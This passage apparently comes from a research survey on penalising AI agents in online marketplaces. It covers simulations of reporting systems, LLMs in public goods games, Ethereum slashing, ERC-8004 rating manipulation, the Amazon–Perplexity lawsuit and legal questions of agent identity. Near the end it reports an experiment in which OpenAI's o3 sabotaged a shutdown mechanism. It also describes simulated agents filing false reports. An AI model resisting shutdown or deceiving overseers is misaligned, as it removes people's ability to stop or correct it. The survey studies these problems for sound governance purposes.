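The gap between RepVote and EscRepVote widens with time. To keep its reliability at 2/3 or above, an agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only 9 under EscRepVote.

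The escalation in EscRepVote only reduces a reporter's influence. EscRepVote never removes an agent for false reporting, however often it happens, and it permanently excludes an agent after its first proven violation. The experiment therefore does not test graduated exclusion like that simulated in the survival game.

Reporters' reliability matters even though no agent is removed unless the verifier agrees. The verifier makes mistakes, so any false report it checks could get an innocent agent removed. Ignoring unreliable reporters reduces this risk and the number of checks needed.

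### How well the five systems found violators

To compare the systems, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the shares of violators and compliant agents that each system had removed by every round. They plotted the first share against the second and divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. A system that removes both groups at steady rates and ends with 60 per cent of violators and 20 per cent of compliant agents gone scores 3.

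The results below are averages over eight runs for each kind of bad agent:

| Environment and bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
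| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
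| Fishery, told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote comes first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score is 1.77. Backfire scores best in five settings, all with agents that had been told or encouraged to misuse reports. Such agents file so many false reports that they quickly get themselves removed. But Backfire also has the lowest score in the table, 0.72 against fine-tuned chatbot agents, where it does worse than random removal. An enforcer could choose Backfire if it knows it faces crude abuse, but EscRepVote would be safer if it doesn't know what it faces.

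Even with a weak verifier, Checked beat Naive in 11 of 12 settings and tied with it in the other. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight settings, though its usage ranged from 63 to 171 per cent of Checked's.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test of different penalty sizes, Ye and Steinhardt ran EscRepVote four times per setting. With the same penalty, it scored 3.40 against fine-tuned marketing agents, compared with 2.76 over eight runs in the main experiment. Against chatbot agents told to win, it scored 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as the penalty rose, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to random variation. The gap between 3.25 and 3.38 in the table therefore means little, but the gap between Backfire's best and worst scores probably reflects a real weakness.

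These scores measure which agents each system removes, not whether the remaining agents behaved better. The remaining agents could see that others had disappeared, but a false reporter received no direct notice that its reliability had fallen. Any benefit from lowering its reliability therefore probably came from limiting the reporter's influence, with little from deterrence.

A false reporter could also regain influence by resetting its identity. Under EscRepVote, one rejected report lowers the reporter's reliability to 1/3, while a newcomer starts at 2/3. Starting newcomers at 1/3 would remove this advantage, but an honest newcomer's report would then not be enough to trigger a check. The simulations do not show how much this would matter, because no agents joined or rejoined during them.

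### Language models that pay to punish

In Naive, an agent gives up nothing to report a rival, and a platform carries out the penalty. Without a platform, an agent has to give up some of its own payoff to punish another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would do this in a public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation.

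Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. A player gets back only about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it earns more by contributing nothing, although the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

Before contributing, each player chooses between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members can use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward token costs the giver 1 and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment token costs the giver 1 and takes 3 from the recipient. Players receive new labels every round, so they cannot track an offender across rounds, build up a reputation or ostracise anyone. A fine can still affect the offender immediately.

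| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
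| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The humans punished more than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. GPT-4o hardly punished at all. This may be partly because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four.

The models' earnings give a rough estimate of how much they punished, which the ratios do not show. Without punishment, players who contribute c tokens on average should earn 40 + 0.6c each per round. GPT-4o's players earned almost exactly that. Llama's earned about 4 tokens less, which implies roughly one punishment token per player per round alongside a much larger number of rewards. In the single run with o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, players fell almost 11 tokens short and earned less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

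The models built for step-by-step reasoning, o1 and o3-mini, contributed less than the others. The written reasoning from o1-mini included the argument that contributing nothing was the best choice in a group without sanctions, and the model chose that group in most rounds. An agent that is free to move to a group without sanctions can avoid punishment. The comparison does not show that sanctions caused the high contributions elsewhere, because a cooperative model might both contribute more and prefer the group with sanctions.

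These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but two later studies also give little support to peer punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that agents of every model size tested contributed slightly less when they could punish each other. Players that contributed more also attracted more punishment, which removes the reason to contribute. Humans sometimes punish generous players too, often in retaliation. The agents showed almost no sign of retaliating, since the punishment they received in one round was nearly uncorrelated with the punishment they handed out in the next.

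*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs. Across 11 models, contributions fell furthest among those that spent the most on punishment. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. The correlation alone does not prove that punishment lowered contributions, because falling contributions may have provoked the punishment. But together with the direct comparison in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, it suggests that a marketplace should not rely on its agents to fine each other sensibly just because people often do.

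### Short runs, model judges and simple labels

Fifteen rounds are few for a system that relies on long records. EscRepVote's mathematical advantage over RepVote grows with the number of reports, and Ye and Steinhardt proved it for a single agent that lies at a steady rate and a verifier that makes no mistakes. A cleverer agent could file true reports until it had a strong record, then sacrifice that record when a false report was most valuable. The agents also saw only their five most recent rounds, so the experiment could hardly have shown them learning such a strategy over a long period.

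Language models also decided what counted as a violation. One model judged every agent for the final scores and agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents. The model used for the scores tended to miss violations, so some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false may have been true. It could read the agents' private reasoning, which the verifier inside the simulation could not. A bad agent might try to mislead that verifier with carefully written posts, but the study did not test this.

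An agent was scored as a violator if the judge found at least one clear violation in the whole run, so a single careless claim counted as much as fraud in every round. Removal could also affect this label, because an agent removed in the second round had less time to break a norm than one that stayed to the end. If a bad agent was removed because of a false report before its first violation, it was scored as a compliant agent wrongly removed.

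The populations were equally simple, with half the agents made to behave well and half made to behave badly. An ordinary agent selling translations might deliver complete contracts for months, then start leaving out clauses when its owner switches to a cheaper model. None of the simulated agents had an owner who could lose money when the agent was removed, repair it or open another account.

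## Observed practice: fines, suspensions and bans in running systems

Records of running systems show which penalties an enforcer imposed and for what. They seldom show what the owners would have done without those penalties, because hardly anyone runs a second copy of a market without penalties for comparison.

### Automatic penalties on Ethereum

Ethereum depends on validators, programs that check new blocks of transactions and vote on them. An owner deposits a stake for each validator, typically 32 ether (ETH), the network's currency, and earns more ether while the validator does its work. A validator makes far fewer choices than the translation seller, but it acts for an owner and can break rules.

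Ethereum's official guide, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, lists three offences that lead to slashing: proposing two different blocks for the same time slot, voting for two candidates for the same block, and casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which would amount to changing history. Each offence leaves two conflicting messages signed by the same validator, so other validators can verify it without judging the validator's intentions.

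The penalty starts once a block includes this proof. eth2book's *Slashing*, by Benjamin Edgington, explains that the validator proposing that block earns a reward. Ethereum's code also includes a separate reward for whoever finds the evidence, but the network does not use it because a proposer could steal the report. Detection therefore relies on volunteers, although one is enough.

Slashing costs a validator money in three ways:

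- Ethereum immediately destroys a small part of the stake, currently 0.0078125 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH.
- It begins removing the validator, which takes 36 days. During this time the validator earns nothing for voting and pays the same penalties as one that is absent. On a network of 500,000 validators, eth2book puts this cost at up to 0.083 ETH, about ten times the initial penalty.
- On day 18 it deducts a correlation penalty, which grows with the number of validators slashed at about the same time.

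The correlation penalty is

min(B, 3 × S × B / T),

where B is the validator's stake, T is the total stake on the network, and S is the combined stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. If those validators held an eighth of the total, each would lose three eighths of its own stake, or 12 of 32 ETH. If they held a third or more, each would lose everything. A lone offender loses practically nothing on day 18, so the whole episode costs it about 0.09 ETH, less than 0.3 per cent of its stake.

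The formula reflects the danger, since one validator signing conflicting votes can do little harm, but many doing so together may be part of an attempt to confirm two conflicting histories. It also gives owners a reason to avoid the most popular software, because if a bug made thousands of validators sign conflicting votes, their owners would lose far more than the owner of a single faulty machine.

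Ethereum punishes validators less for missing votes than for casting contradictory ones. A validator that misses a vote loses roughly what it would have earned, but stays in the network. If more than a third of the stake stops voting, the network can no longer finalise blocks, and it starts to drain the absent validators' stakes until they hold less than a third. Blackledge and colleagues pointed out that an agent excluded for staying away is still absent. On Ethereum, draining the stakes does help, because finality needs two thirds of whatever stake remains.

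### Attacks and operating errors

Most slashed validators seem to have been slashed because their operators were careless. As far as eth2book could determine, in every case but one the operator had run the same validator's keys on two machines, perhaps to keep a backup ready. The exception was a validator that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to validators.

This record would look the same whether slashing deterred attackers, nobody wanted to attack, or buying enough stake for an attack was too expensive even without slashing. We cannot tell from the list of slashed validators which explanation is right, because it includes only the owners whom the penalty failed to stop.

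The initial penalty for a 32 ETH validator began at 0.25 ETH and rose to 0.5 and then 1 ETH, before Ethereum's developers cut it to the present 0.0078 ETH. Comparing the number of offences before and after the cut may reveal little about whether larger fines deter them, because the software and the number of validators also changed during those years. The size of the fine may also hardly matter when an owner leaves a backup running by mistake, since the owner has not weighed the fine against any gain.

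The penalty was cut partly because the old rate could discourage useful behaviour. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* argues that penalties should be high for critical attacks but should not create risks that deter owners from merging several validators into one. The initial penalty is proportional to the stake, so a merged validator with 320 ETH would have lost 10 ETH at once for a single mistake at the old rate, and would now lose about 0.08 ETH.

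Slashing applies to a validator's key, so the owner can withdraw the remaining stake after the 36 days, deposit it under a new key and start again. Changing keys does not recover the fine, which is what the economic models predict for a stake.

The translation marketplace could also require sellers to post a stake, but it could not prove misconduct in the same way, because a seller that omits a third of a contract from its translation does not sign two contradictory messages.

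### Ratings without penalties

Agents registered under ERC-8004 have no stake to lose. The standard's first registries opened on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. An identity registry records who owns an agent and where to find its services, and a reputation registry collects ratings. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports no working copy of this third registry on the three blockchains by 13 May 2026.

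The only sanction in these registries is a bad rating; they provide no way to fine, suspend or ban an agent. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004*, an earlier draft of the standard, leaves slashing to outside services that validate agents' work. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8004*, a project called AgentChain described its own service of this kind. According to the project, a worker locks collateral before a computing task, and a challenger who proves one step of the computation wrong receives the collateral. The method works only for tasks that another machine can repeat exactly, which rules out most translation.

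The draft version required an agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it, so an agent that expected a complaint could presumably refuse. The deployed contract accepts ratings from any address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. This prevents agents from blocking complaints, but it also lets others rate agents they have never dealt with.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

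| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
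| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose funds could be traced to the same original source. Shared funding does not prove that the same party controls the accounts, since strangers may withdraw their first ether from the same exchange. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like the work of software than of independent customers.

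Anyone can impose the registry's only sanction, a low score, on an innocent agent for a few cents. The contract accepts almost any number as a rating, and its summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but a bad agent could still repair its score. On each blockchain, the median agent in the sample needed only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

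The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings and expects buyers to select reviewers they trust, but Xiong and colleagues point out that the services meant to assess reviewers do not exist yet. Even a low score is weak evidence of bad work. Among agents with both flagged and ordinary ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

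Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether any agent lost business because its score changed. Agents usually had little business to lose, because the median agent on Base whose payments they could trace had received 70 cents. The danger would grow with the sums involved. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that if a buyer's program turns such a score directly into a payment decision, it can risk any amount, since the registry sets no limit. Its own design limits payments according to the trust that honest agents extend to one another, so inventing more identities does not raise the limit.

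### Selling or replacing an identity

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell or give away. The new owner takes over the agent's ratings, good or bad, but has to supply their own payment address because the contract deletes the old one. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that an agent may perform differently after a sale, so its ratings could mislead the next client.

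*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that owners transferred 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents in roughly two weeks, some more than once. Of these transfers, 83 per cent happened within about a day and a half of the launch, when the identities had hardly any reputation to sell. At the time of the study, 394 wallets held the 10,000 agents. Platforms may have made many of the transfers to hand out identities they had registered in bulk. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot passed 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses.

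Replacing an identity is even easier than selling one. A single transaction can register many agents, and the largest batch on Ethereum contained 182. A new identity has no ratings, but fewer than 5 per cent of registered agents on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain had any, so a penalised agent that returned there under a new name would look like almost all the others. A newcomer penalty would apply to nearly every agent, but without one, a reset costs little more than the transaction fee.

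### Withholding payment

The draft escrow standard *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) requires no stake from the provider in its core design, so a provider can lose only its pay. If the translation seller delivered an incomplete contract and the evaluator noticed, the seller would lose its fee for that job and could accept another at once.

The evaluator's decision is final, and the client may act as its own evaluator. Such a client could receive a perfect translation, reject it and keep its money. It could also simply wait, because anyone can trigger a refund once the deadline has passed, even if the provider has delivered.

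An outside evaluator may instead be biased toward approving work. In the published reference code, the evaluator's optional fee is deducted from the payment released to the provider, so the evaluator earns it only by approving the work. This would benefit a provider that relies on careless checking.

ERC-8183 does not itself penalise a careless or corrupt evaluator, although Crapis and colleagues recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. In the developers' discussion of *ERC-8183*, one contributor proposed that evaluators deposit a stake, wait through a warm-up period and then receive jobs at random, so that a client could not choose its own evaluator. Another post announced a trial evaluation service on a test network, with no staking required for now.

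A client can also attach a small program, called a hook, to a job. Crapis and colleagues suggest hooks that refuse any provider whose ERC-8004 reputation falls below a threshold. Bad ratings would then exclude a provider from that client's jobs, but a single cheap rating could push a provider over or under the threshold. The reference code does not run the hook when the client assigns a provider to an existing job, so the check would have to happen at another step, such as funding.

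The reference code has no function for suspending a provider from the whole market. Its administrator can set fees and decide which hooks clients may use, but can also replace the contract's code and so could add a suspension function later. A market built on this code therefore still has a central authority.

### Suspension by a platform

An ordinary platform operator has stronger tools. Gatta and colleagues note that it can suspend or exclude participants, keep their transaction histories, and require a verified payment method or business credentials. Banning a payment card blocks every account that uses it, rather than a single account. If the operator has verified the translation seller's business, it can ban all of that business's agents, and the owner would need another company to return.

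A list of such powers does not show how often banned owners come back. Operators can count only the returns they detect. An owner who comes back with a new account, card and address looks like a newcomer, so a low count could mean that bans work or that detection fails. Some returns are easier to find on public blockchains, where researchers can trace the source of a new account's first funds. Xiong and colleagues used this method to group reviewers. ERC-8004 has no bans, so they could not have used the method to measure returns after a ban there.

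### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard it can be to exclude an agent that acts through a customer's account. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity called the suit meritless and said Amazon objected to agents because they do not look at advertisements.

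Amazon and Perplexity had already argued about how Perplexity's shopping assistant identified itself. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. If so, Amazon's software could not easily tell the assistant from a person using Chrome, and blocking the assistant might have blocked human shoppers too.

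The assistant's design adds to the difficulty, because Amazon deals with a customer's browser and login while Perplexity's servers direct the clicks. According to the appeals court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the shopper's browser and sends them from the shopper's computer to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the site.

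Amazon could close the accounts of shoppers who used Comet, but it would lose their business. It could try to block the browser, but it would have to recognise it first. It sued the company behind the assistant, so changing the assistant's name or version would not get around the lawsuit.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Chesney, a federal judge in California, barred Perplexity from using its Comet assistant on Amazon while the case continued. According to Search Engine Journal, she treated the shopper's consent and Amazon's permission as separate requirements, so shoppers who gave Comet their passwords did not give it the right to use them on Amazon. She delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March that the appeals court had suspended the ban.

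On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) summarises the central holding as being that, on the facts presented, the shopper "accesses" Amazon's website under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the AI tool does not. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) add that the court thought Amazon unlikely to succeed under California's equivalent law. On this reasoning, the alleged disguise matters less for those claims, because Perplexity probably did not enter the site itself.

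MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also thought a ban would reduce consumers' choice and needlessly hold back a new technology. In the earlier examples, excluding an agent mainly hurt its owner or a group that needed its help, but this ban would also have taken a tool away from shoppers whom nobody had accused of anything.

The judges noted limits to their ruling, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026). The court relied on the fact that the assistant needs directions from its user, so an agent that shopped on its own initiative might be treated differently. The court also only removed an order against Perplexity and did not order Amazon to serve Comet.

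On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision concerned only the temporary ban, and the district court still had to decide the suit. The March ban was in force for a day or two at most, so Amazon's records cannot show whether keeping the assistant out would have made customers' accounts safer.

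## Legal analysis: who bears the penalty when agents are copied, altered or sold

Amazon sued Perplexity rather than its Comet assistant because a court can give orders to a company and seize its money if it disobeys. Lawyers disagree about whether the law could also usefully penalise an agent. The answer matters when somebody copies, alters or sells an agent, because a court penalising the agent would have to find it again, rather than just find its owner. Lawyers can work out who would have to pay under a given rule, but legal analysis can't show how many owners would obey it. Most of the rules that lawyers have suggested for agents have not been adopted.

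### Whether an agent can be punished

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary penalties can influence AI agents. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom. AI agents do not value either by default, so it is unclear why losing them would change an agent's behaviour. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that a robot maximises whatever its programmers told it to maximise. Similarly, a bad reputation has no effect on an agent that is indifferent to it.

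Developers could build agents that do value these things, but Kolt expects this to create new dangers. An agent with savings to protect has a conflict of interest whenever it works for somebody else. The translation agent, for example, might refuse a profitable job because it could be fined for a mistake. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, and switching an agent off is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm.

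Kolt also argues that penalties often address the wrong problem. They suit a person who could do the job properly but prefers not to, such as a chief executive who puts personal gain ahead of the shareholders. Software, however, often fails because it cannot do the job. A customer-service agent may misstate a company's policy because the question was unlike anything in its training data. If the translation agent drops clauses because it cannot process long files, a fine will not make it able to process them.

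*How to Count AIs* argues instead that penalties affect any agent that pursues goals. Agents that write software or plan events already change course when one method fails or becomes too expensive, and a legal penalty is another expense. Even an agent that doesn't want money for its own sake needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything else. An agent that manages a warehouse cannot buy stock if its account is empty, and it cannot run unless somebody pays for its computing. A competent agent will therefore avoid conduct that is likely to reduce its resources, whether or not it is conscious or can feel fear.

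This argument holds only if the penalty sets back the agent's goal and the agent learns about the penalty while it is working. An agent whose only goal is to finish one translation by noon loses nothing if its owner pays a fine next month, and an agent without memory may never find out about the fine. The argument is therefore most convincing for long-running agents that control a budget. *How to Count AIs* offers sceptics an online interactive simulation as evidence that current models respond to legal penalties, but this is a demonstration, not a study of agents in a real market.

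The two positions disagree about deterrence, which matters much less when a sanction is meant to disable the agent. Seizing an agent's computing budget stops it even if it doesn't plan ahead, and the threat of seizure may also deter an agent that does.

Kolt's warning about shutdown does apply to disabling, because an agent that resists is harder to stop. *How to Count AIs* cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. An agent can therefore resist even if nobody programmed it to value its freedom. A marketplace can partly avoid the problem because it only has to close an account it controls, and can leave the program running elsewhere.

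Existing law can penalize only a person or a company, even if an AI agent made the decision that led to the penalty. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that the law treats an agent as software or property, without legal personhood, the capacity to act or a guilty mind. Krook considers making agents responsible for crimes but rejects the idea as impractical.

### A new name for the same agent

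After an identity reset, the translation seller's program works under a new name, while its suspension, bad ratings and any unpaid fine stay with the old one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* attributes this problem to the ease with which an agent can acquire new credentials, whereas people cannot easily change their fingerprints or social relationships. An enforcer that punishes an identifier must therefore either make identifiers hard to replace or make the penalty reach somebody behind them.

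The most direct rule is to make owners answerable for all their agents. *How to Count AIs* uses the term "thin identity" for a reliable link between each action and a responsible human, and compares this with the rules that require banks to know their customers. Agents would have to present registered credentials, and businesses would have to check them or face penalties, which might include sharing liability for any harm. Buyers would see only that the credential was valid, as with a card payment, but investigators could obtain the owner's name through legal process.

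Once the enforcer knows who the owner is, it still needs a legal rule for when the owner must pay. Krook discusses agents that commit crimes by hiring people through online job platforms, and proposes two kinds of liability for users. Users would be strictly liable, with no proof of fault required, where a risk is common knowledge. If they knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards, they would commit an offence based on intent. Developers would be liable under corporate governance rules and strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. If similar rules applied to the translation marketplace, the owner could not escape liability by renaming the agent or by arguing that it had not foreseen the missing clauses.

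*How to Count AIs* accepts that owners should often pay but argues that penalizing them is not enough. It imagines a legal system that could punish Walmart, but not the employee, for a murder the employee committed. Walmart cannot watch every employee all the time, whereas the employee can simply choose not to commit the murder. Similarly, an owner may train and instruct an agent carefully and still be unable to predict what it will do, and the paper argues that punishing such an owner deters nothing.

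Strict liability, which makes an owner pay for every failure, gives the owner a reason to run fewer agents, choose more reliable ones or keep them away from risky work, even if the owner could not have prevented a particular failure. But it may also drive out careful owners who cannot afford the occasional unforeseeable loss.

A harder problem for owner liability is that an agent may have no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Other owners may hide behind anonymous shell companies. The paper's precedent for such cases is maritime law. Ships can cause great harm while their owners are far away, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owners do not appear and settle, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay the claim. A court could similarly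 seize an agent's operating funds or revoke its registration, which the paper proposes making a condition of doing business.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* relies on a sanctioned agent's suppliers to stop it from registering again. Most agents run on large language models that only a few identifiable companies can afford to train. Those companies could demand valid credentials and check a list of sanctioned agents before providing a service. Other agents would also avoid trading with a sanctioned agent because they could be sanctioned for serving it. The paper's historical model is outlawry, in which medieval courts withdrew the law's protection from an offender and left private individuals to carry out the punishment.

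These checks would miss an owner who downloads a freely available model and runs it privately, although that agent would still need trading partners. The rule might treat those partners unfairly, because a buyer could deal with a sanctioned agent under its new name without any way of knowing. The law could excuse buyers who had checked the list, but the excuse would then cover every purchase from a violator whose new name was not yet listed.

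Penalising the owner can also harm people who had nothing to do with the violation. If a firm runs a hundred agents and one breaks the rules, banning the firm cuts off the customers of the other ninety-nine. A milder rule in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* would put any new agents of a sanctioned operator on probation. The other ninety-nine could keep working, but the operator could not immediately replace the suspended agent with one that had full privileges.

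### A parallel copy

The owner may not need a new name if it already runs two copies of the translation program under different accounts. When the marketplace suspends one copy for leaving out clauses, the owner can send its jobs to the other, so the suspension barely reduces the owner's output.

*How to Count AIs* uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must tell them apart. But suppose both twins are satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then willingly confess to Betty's offences, or give Betty all her money before a court can seize it, so the law has to punish both twins to deter them.

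A penalty for an agent should cover all the programs that pursue the same goals and no others. *How to Count AIs* calls the ability to group programs in this way thick identity. A Brazilian court faced a similar problem in a paternity case, where a DNA test could not determine which of two identical twins was the father and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support, so one man had to pay for a child who was not his.

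Copies of a model do not necessarily share a goal. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of two copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They might cooperate, since a flight would be booked either way, or each might spend whatever money it controlled on its own destination. Their parameters are identical, so comparing them would not show whether the copies would cooperate.

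The Palisade Research experiment offers a little evidence about how models treat their copies. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. *How to Count AIs* infers that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies, but the models may just have reacted to more dramatic wording.

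Because goals are hard to observe, *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal structure that doesn't require observing them. An Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, would be a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owner would give a managing agent a private key, a secret code for signing the company's decisions. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as viewing network settings or spending up to $100. A public registry would let anyone check a signature in a fraction of a second.

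Courts would recognize only the A-corp, whether it contained one agent or eighteen. If a copy of the translation program signed a contract with the A-corp's credentials and then left out a third of the clauses, the A-corp would have broken the contract. It could not argue that the copy had exceeded its authority, because the copy would have no separate legal existence. Any damages would come out of the assets that all the copies used, so the owner could not protect the business by blaming one of them.

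*How to Count AIs* predicts that this arrangement will produce groups with common goals. A managing agent that shares its key with a program pursuing different goals may lose the company's money or become liable for that program's offences, so it has a reason to give broad powers only to programs it trusts and narrow ones to the rest. The Istanbul copy might let the Copenhagen copy research taxi prices but not buy tickets. Some managers will misjudge whom to trust, and their A-corps will run out of money and be unable to pay for computing. Over time, the surviving A-corps should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and therefore respond to fines.

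The prediction rests on an analogy with human firms, which grow or fail for similar reasons. But competition takes time, and customers would bear losses from A-corps that failed in the meantime. Competition also rewards an A-corp for breaking the law if it seldom gets caught.

An owner could also put each copy in its own A-corp, so that a penalty against one would not affect the others. *How to Count AIs* argues that registration and capital costs would discourage this, and points out that AT&T has not split into millions of subsidiaries. But the translation seller's owner would need only two A-corps to keep one in reserve. Public ownership records offer better protection, because the marketplace could see that both had the same owner and suspend them together.

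The A-corp also raises Kolt's concern about conflicts of interest again, since it deliberately gives agents assets that they have a reason to protect. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that an A-corp's agents may pursue goals that its owner does not share. The owner could respond by withdrawing the assets and closing the company, or by letting successful agents use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. Either way, the owner would have to manage the conflicts of interest that Kolt wanted to avoid.

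How many copies a sanction should cover depends on what went wrong. If one firm told its copy to skip long clauses, suspending every copy of the model would punish hundreds of other firms for using the same product. If the fault lies in the model, suspending only one firm's copies would leave other firms' copies delivering incomplete contracts. Suspending every copy would then work like a product recall, but blameless firms would still lose income, which is a reason to make the developer compensate them.

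### A slightly altered model

An owner can also change the program slightly and claim that the suspended agent no longer exists. To reject that claim, an enforcer would need a threshold for how much change makes a new agent, which Idowu and colleagues left open.

No percentage of changed parameters would be a sensible threshold for treating an altered agent as a new one. Changing 1 per cent might correct the fault that caused the missing clauses, or it might leave the model's translations as they were. An owner can also transform an agent's conduct by rewriting its instructions without changing any parameters. *How to Count AIs* compares the problem with the ship of Theseus, whose crew gradually replaced every plank. An agent may receive updated parameters, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains, although no single change seemed to create a new agent.

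Tests of behaviour would not settle whether two agents are the same either, because agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Researchers also still understand little of what a model's parameters represent. Some registration schemes would check a hash of the agent's code, a short fingerprint that can prove two files are identical. But even a trivial edit changes the hash, so a ban that relied on hashes would no longer apply after the next routine update.

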